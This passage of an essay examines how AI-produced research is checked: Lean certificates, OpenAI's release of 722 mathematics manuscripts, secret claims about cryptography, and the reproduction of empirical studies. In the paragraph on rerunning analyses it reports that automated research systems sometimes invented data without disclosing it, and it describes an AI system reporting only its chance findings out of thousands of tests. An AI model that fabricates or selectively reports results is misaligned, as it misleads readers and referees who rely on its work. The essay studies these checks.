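The communities had a large stake in their certificate, because Lean would have lost much of its value to mathematicians if they had certified a false proof of so famous a problem. A mistake would also have been easy to expose. Dozens of people built the library and obtained the same export file, and Sutherland published instructions for a check that takes under four minutes on a computer with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. In terms of the checking condition, a check took very little effort and the exposure rate was close to one.

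The check doesn't show why the hypothesis is true. KIberblick noted two days after the release that nobody yet understood the proof. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, according to Michael Rubinstein's note *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It is less than 1/200 the length of the original, but still a lot of code to read.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that relying on a Lean certificate is still basically an appeal to authority. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but doesn't think he knows they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Hardwig's layperson was always in this position, and now leading number theorists were too, at least for a while. Unlike the layperson, they could rerun the check, so they didn't have to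 rely on anyone's competence or honesty about the steps of the proof.

### When the statement is hard to read

Few theorems have a one-line statement built on a well-tested library. According to Xena, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib lacked the definitions. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of code define the objects in the theorem's statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

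He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because a random mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false. A successful proof gives less protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

Checking can also require equipment that outsiders don't have. When Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. His own machine ran out of memory, and he told the company that he couldn't vouch for the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so he was checking the company's work on its own computer.

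Formalising a proof used to take experts years, which kept the method out of ordinary research. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly that changed. In May 2026 researchers at Meta released a formalisation of 26 mathematics textbooks that contained many errors. By September a swarm of Anthropic's agents could formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November in 30 hours. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers.

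Easier formalisation also makes it practical to check papers that earlier referees vouched for. Axiom reported that it found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification. All were minor and correctable, but referees had missed them, and so had readers, in many cases for decades.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, so the published results cover about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. They estimate that an average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

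Refereeing the manuscripts would take far longer than producing them. At three reports each and five hours a report, the 722 manuscripts would need 10,830 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work by one expert. Five hours is a low estimate for these papers, one of which has 199 pages.

Lean reduces this burden only where the formal proof covers the main result. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results on 10 October, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena counted 290 results with some Lean code, but in around 38 the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

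One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. Buzzard thinks OpenAI published some formalisations before they were finished, but he has no reason to expect the others to fail his tests. Still, a reader who sees "Lean" beside a result needs to know what the code proves. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website to 103 of the families, puts a Lean badge on those with a formalisation. The badges are more informative than a single stamp for all the papers, but they don't show whether the code covers the main theorem.

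OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof. By 10 October, another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. OpenAI had withdrawn no others by mid-November.

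Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 42 in 10,000, more than three times the retraction rate for all papers from 2021. But OpenAI acted within a day, while journals typically take years to retract a paper. There were no further withdrawals over the next five weeks, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the other unformalised manuscripts are sound, because nobody knows how many of them experts had read closely by then.

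The sign error also shows that papers released together can fail together. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, one of the most important results in the release, relies on two others from the same batch. A reader who treats the 722 manuscripts as independent evidence about the model's reliability will be too confident.

The batch also included a manuscript proving that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. It had its own Lean proof, with a nine-line statement. Six weeks later, Alpöge proved that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, which implies the earlier result.

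### Who stood behind the release

OpenAI listed itself as the author of every manuscript. Friedman calls this highly unusual in mathematics and thinks the company wanted to show off its product. A company has a great deal to lose, but its reputation depends on everything it sells, so one wrong proof among hundreds does it little damage. No individual mathematician's reputation depends on any of these manuscripts.

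The company also limited what it was vouching for. It warned in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and it promised to fix problems quickly and keep every earlier version public. These terms are clearer than most journals' because they show readers which papers had weaker checks and what has changed. But they also let OpenAI announce hundreds of advances on the first day and leave much of the checking to unpaid outsiders.

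OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had helped assemble the group, which drew on comments from hundreds of researchers for its guidelines of 29 September. The group asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, and to stop testing advanced problems on private models.

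OpenAI followed only part of this advice. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it says that it drew on the group's recommendations and published estimates of the computing used. It released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. It refused to stop using private models, arguing that testing them on mathematics helps it develop better tools for scientists.

AGMAI's members were therefore advising on how to publish, and none of them had to vouch that a proof was correct. Readers could easily miss this difference when a company's announcement mentions eminent advisers, just as they could with the 21 people thanked in the materials preprint. Constantin reports that a mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem doubted that all the results had been properly checked.

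Other mathematicians objected to the whole approach. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed an open letter warning that the race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. In June the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had already called for action on the challenges AI poses to the field.

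Lean can't settle disputes about credit either, because a valid formal proof can contain an argument taken from someone else. OpenAI had released ten earlier results in August, and Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting ones used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the argument behind one proof came from a 2016 paper of his. OpenAI had said in its press release that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and later changed the wording.

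### Cryptographic weaknesses kept secret

Proving a claim in cryptography publicly can be dangerous. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* didn't name the algorithms or describe the methods. It said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

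Outsiders can't ask any of Buzzard's four questions because they don't have even the statement. They have the companies' word and some support from governments. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. But the companies had briefed the American government, which had briefed the agency. The confirmation is a second check if the British experts examined the mathematics themselves, but it adds much less if they relied on the briefing.

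Both companies also said they would move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, earlier than planned, which would be an odd expense if they doubted the findings. Each had some reason to exaggerate, since a frightening discovery advertises its models, but inventing one would be risky because several government agencies now know the details and other researchers will be looking for the same weaknesses.

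Secret claims of this kind have been true before. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, which banks used for decades, to resist a method of attack that it kept secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Outsiders reasonably suspected that the unexplained design hid a weakness. Academic researchers rediscovered the method around 1990, and in 1994, about twenty years after the design, Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that the designers had known about it.

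The companies could provide some evidence without publishing an attack. They could post a digital fingerprint, or hash, of their written proofs, using a hash function that the discovery doesn't weaken. The hash would reveal nothing useful now, but once they published the proofs, anyone could confirm that the text hadn't changed. Breaking a test message chosen by outsiders would be much stronger evidence, but it would reveal which algorithm was weak, and the attack may be too slow to carry out.

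### Rerunning an empirical study

Most research claims are about the world, and no program can check those from start to finish. The closest equivalent to checking a proof in Lean is reproduction, which means rerunning a study's code on its data to see whether the published numbers come out. Replication goes further by collecting new data to test whether the finding holds.

Reproduction often fails because the data aren't available. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske and colleagues tried to get the data for 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 and succeeded for only about a quarter. Of the papers they tested, about 54% reproduced exactly, and about 74% reproduced at least approximately. An outsider could therefore confirm the exact numbers of only about one paper in eight.

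Reproduction rates are higher where journals insist on seeing data and code. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2024) checked 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals and reproduced more than 85% of them. It also found coding errors in about a quarter of them. Rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty result, so a successful reproduction doesn't mean the analysis was right.

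AI agents have become good at rerunning the code behind published papers. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) tested this with *CORE-Bench*, a set of tasks built from 90 papers whose code was known to run. On the hardest tasks, agents had to install the software and run the code without instructions, and the best agent succeeded 21% of the time. In December 2025, Kapoor declared the benchmark solved after an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 95%.

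Finding mistakes is harder. In an experiment published in early 2025, Abel Brodeur and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and asked them to reproduce social science papers. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some let it lead and could give it only minimal guidance. The teams without AI reproduced papers successfully 57 percentage points more often than the AI-led teams, and found about one more major error per team. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed.

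If reproduction were cheap, journals could rerun every paper's analysis before publication, provided authors hand over their data. This would help most with AI-generated papers, because Luo and colleagues found that automated systems sometimes made up data without disclosing it. Rerunning the code would give the same numbers, but someone who read the code might notice that it had generated the data. That clue would be missing if the author supplied only the finished data file.

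Rerunning an analysis also doesn't reveal selective reporting. OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems it tried, and the failures don't make its valid proofs any less valid. In empirical research, unreported failures would matter a great deal. If an AI system ran 4,000 tests for effects that didn't exist, about 200 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Each of those 200 analyses could have flawless code and genuine data, so a reader would need to know about the other 3,800 to see the problem.

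### What new data cost, and what they can't show

Replication can expose such chance findings, but it is expensive. The best-documented costs come from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from influential papers. It completed 50 of them in eight years for about $2 million, or roughly $40,000 per completed experiment, including work on the ones it abandoned. None of the original papers gave enough detail for the team to repeat an experiment without asking the authors. If a referee spends five hours on a report and that time is worth $50 an hour, one repeated experiment cost as much as 160 reports.

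A failed replication also doesn't show what went wrong. A project led by the Center for Open Science tried to replicate findings from 164 social science papers and confirmed only about half of them. Most of the failures presumably came from chance, small samples or differences in setting, so a failure is weak evidence that somebody invented the data.

Lind's trial shows how much depends on which check someone runs.

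| Fault in the trial | Rerunning the code | Comparing diaries with hospital records | Running a new trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number copied wrongly into the paper | Finds it | Misses it | Rarely finds it |
| Invented residents | Misses it | Finds it | May cast doubt on the result |
| Falls recorded less carefully for the pill group | Misses it | Finds it if the falls led to hospital | Finds it if the new trial records falls better |
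| A benefit that was only chance | Misses it | Misses it | Usually finds it |

Checking a sample of original records costs far less than a new trial, but it is neglected. Suppose a fifth of Lind's residents don't exist. An inspector who picks ten at random and asks for their hospital or pharmacy records has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of picking at least one invented resident. If only one in twenty is invented, the chance is 40%, and the inspector needs to check about 45 residents to raise it to 90%.

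This works only if somebody outside Lind's team holds matching records that she can't alter. Hospitals and pharmacies do, and her university could ask for them with the residents' consent. The materials preprint had no such outside records, because it described an unnamed firm that no reader could contact. Even if its author had supplied a complete data file and working code, every rerun would have reproduced the published results.
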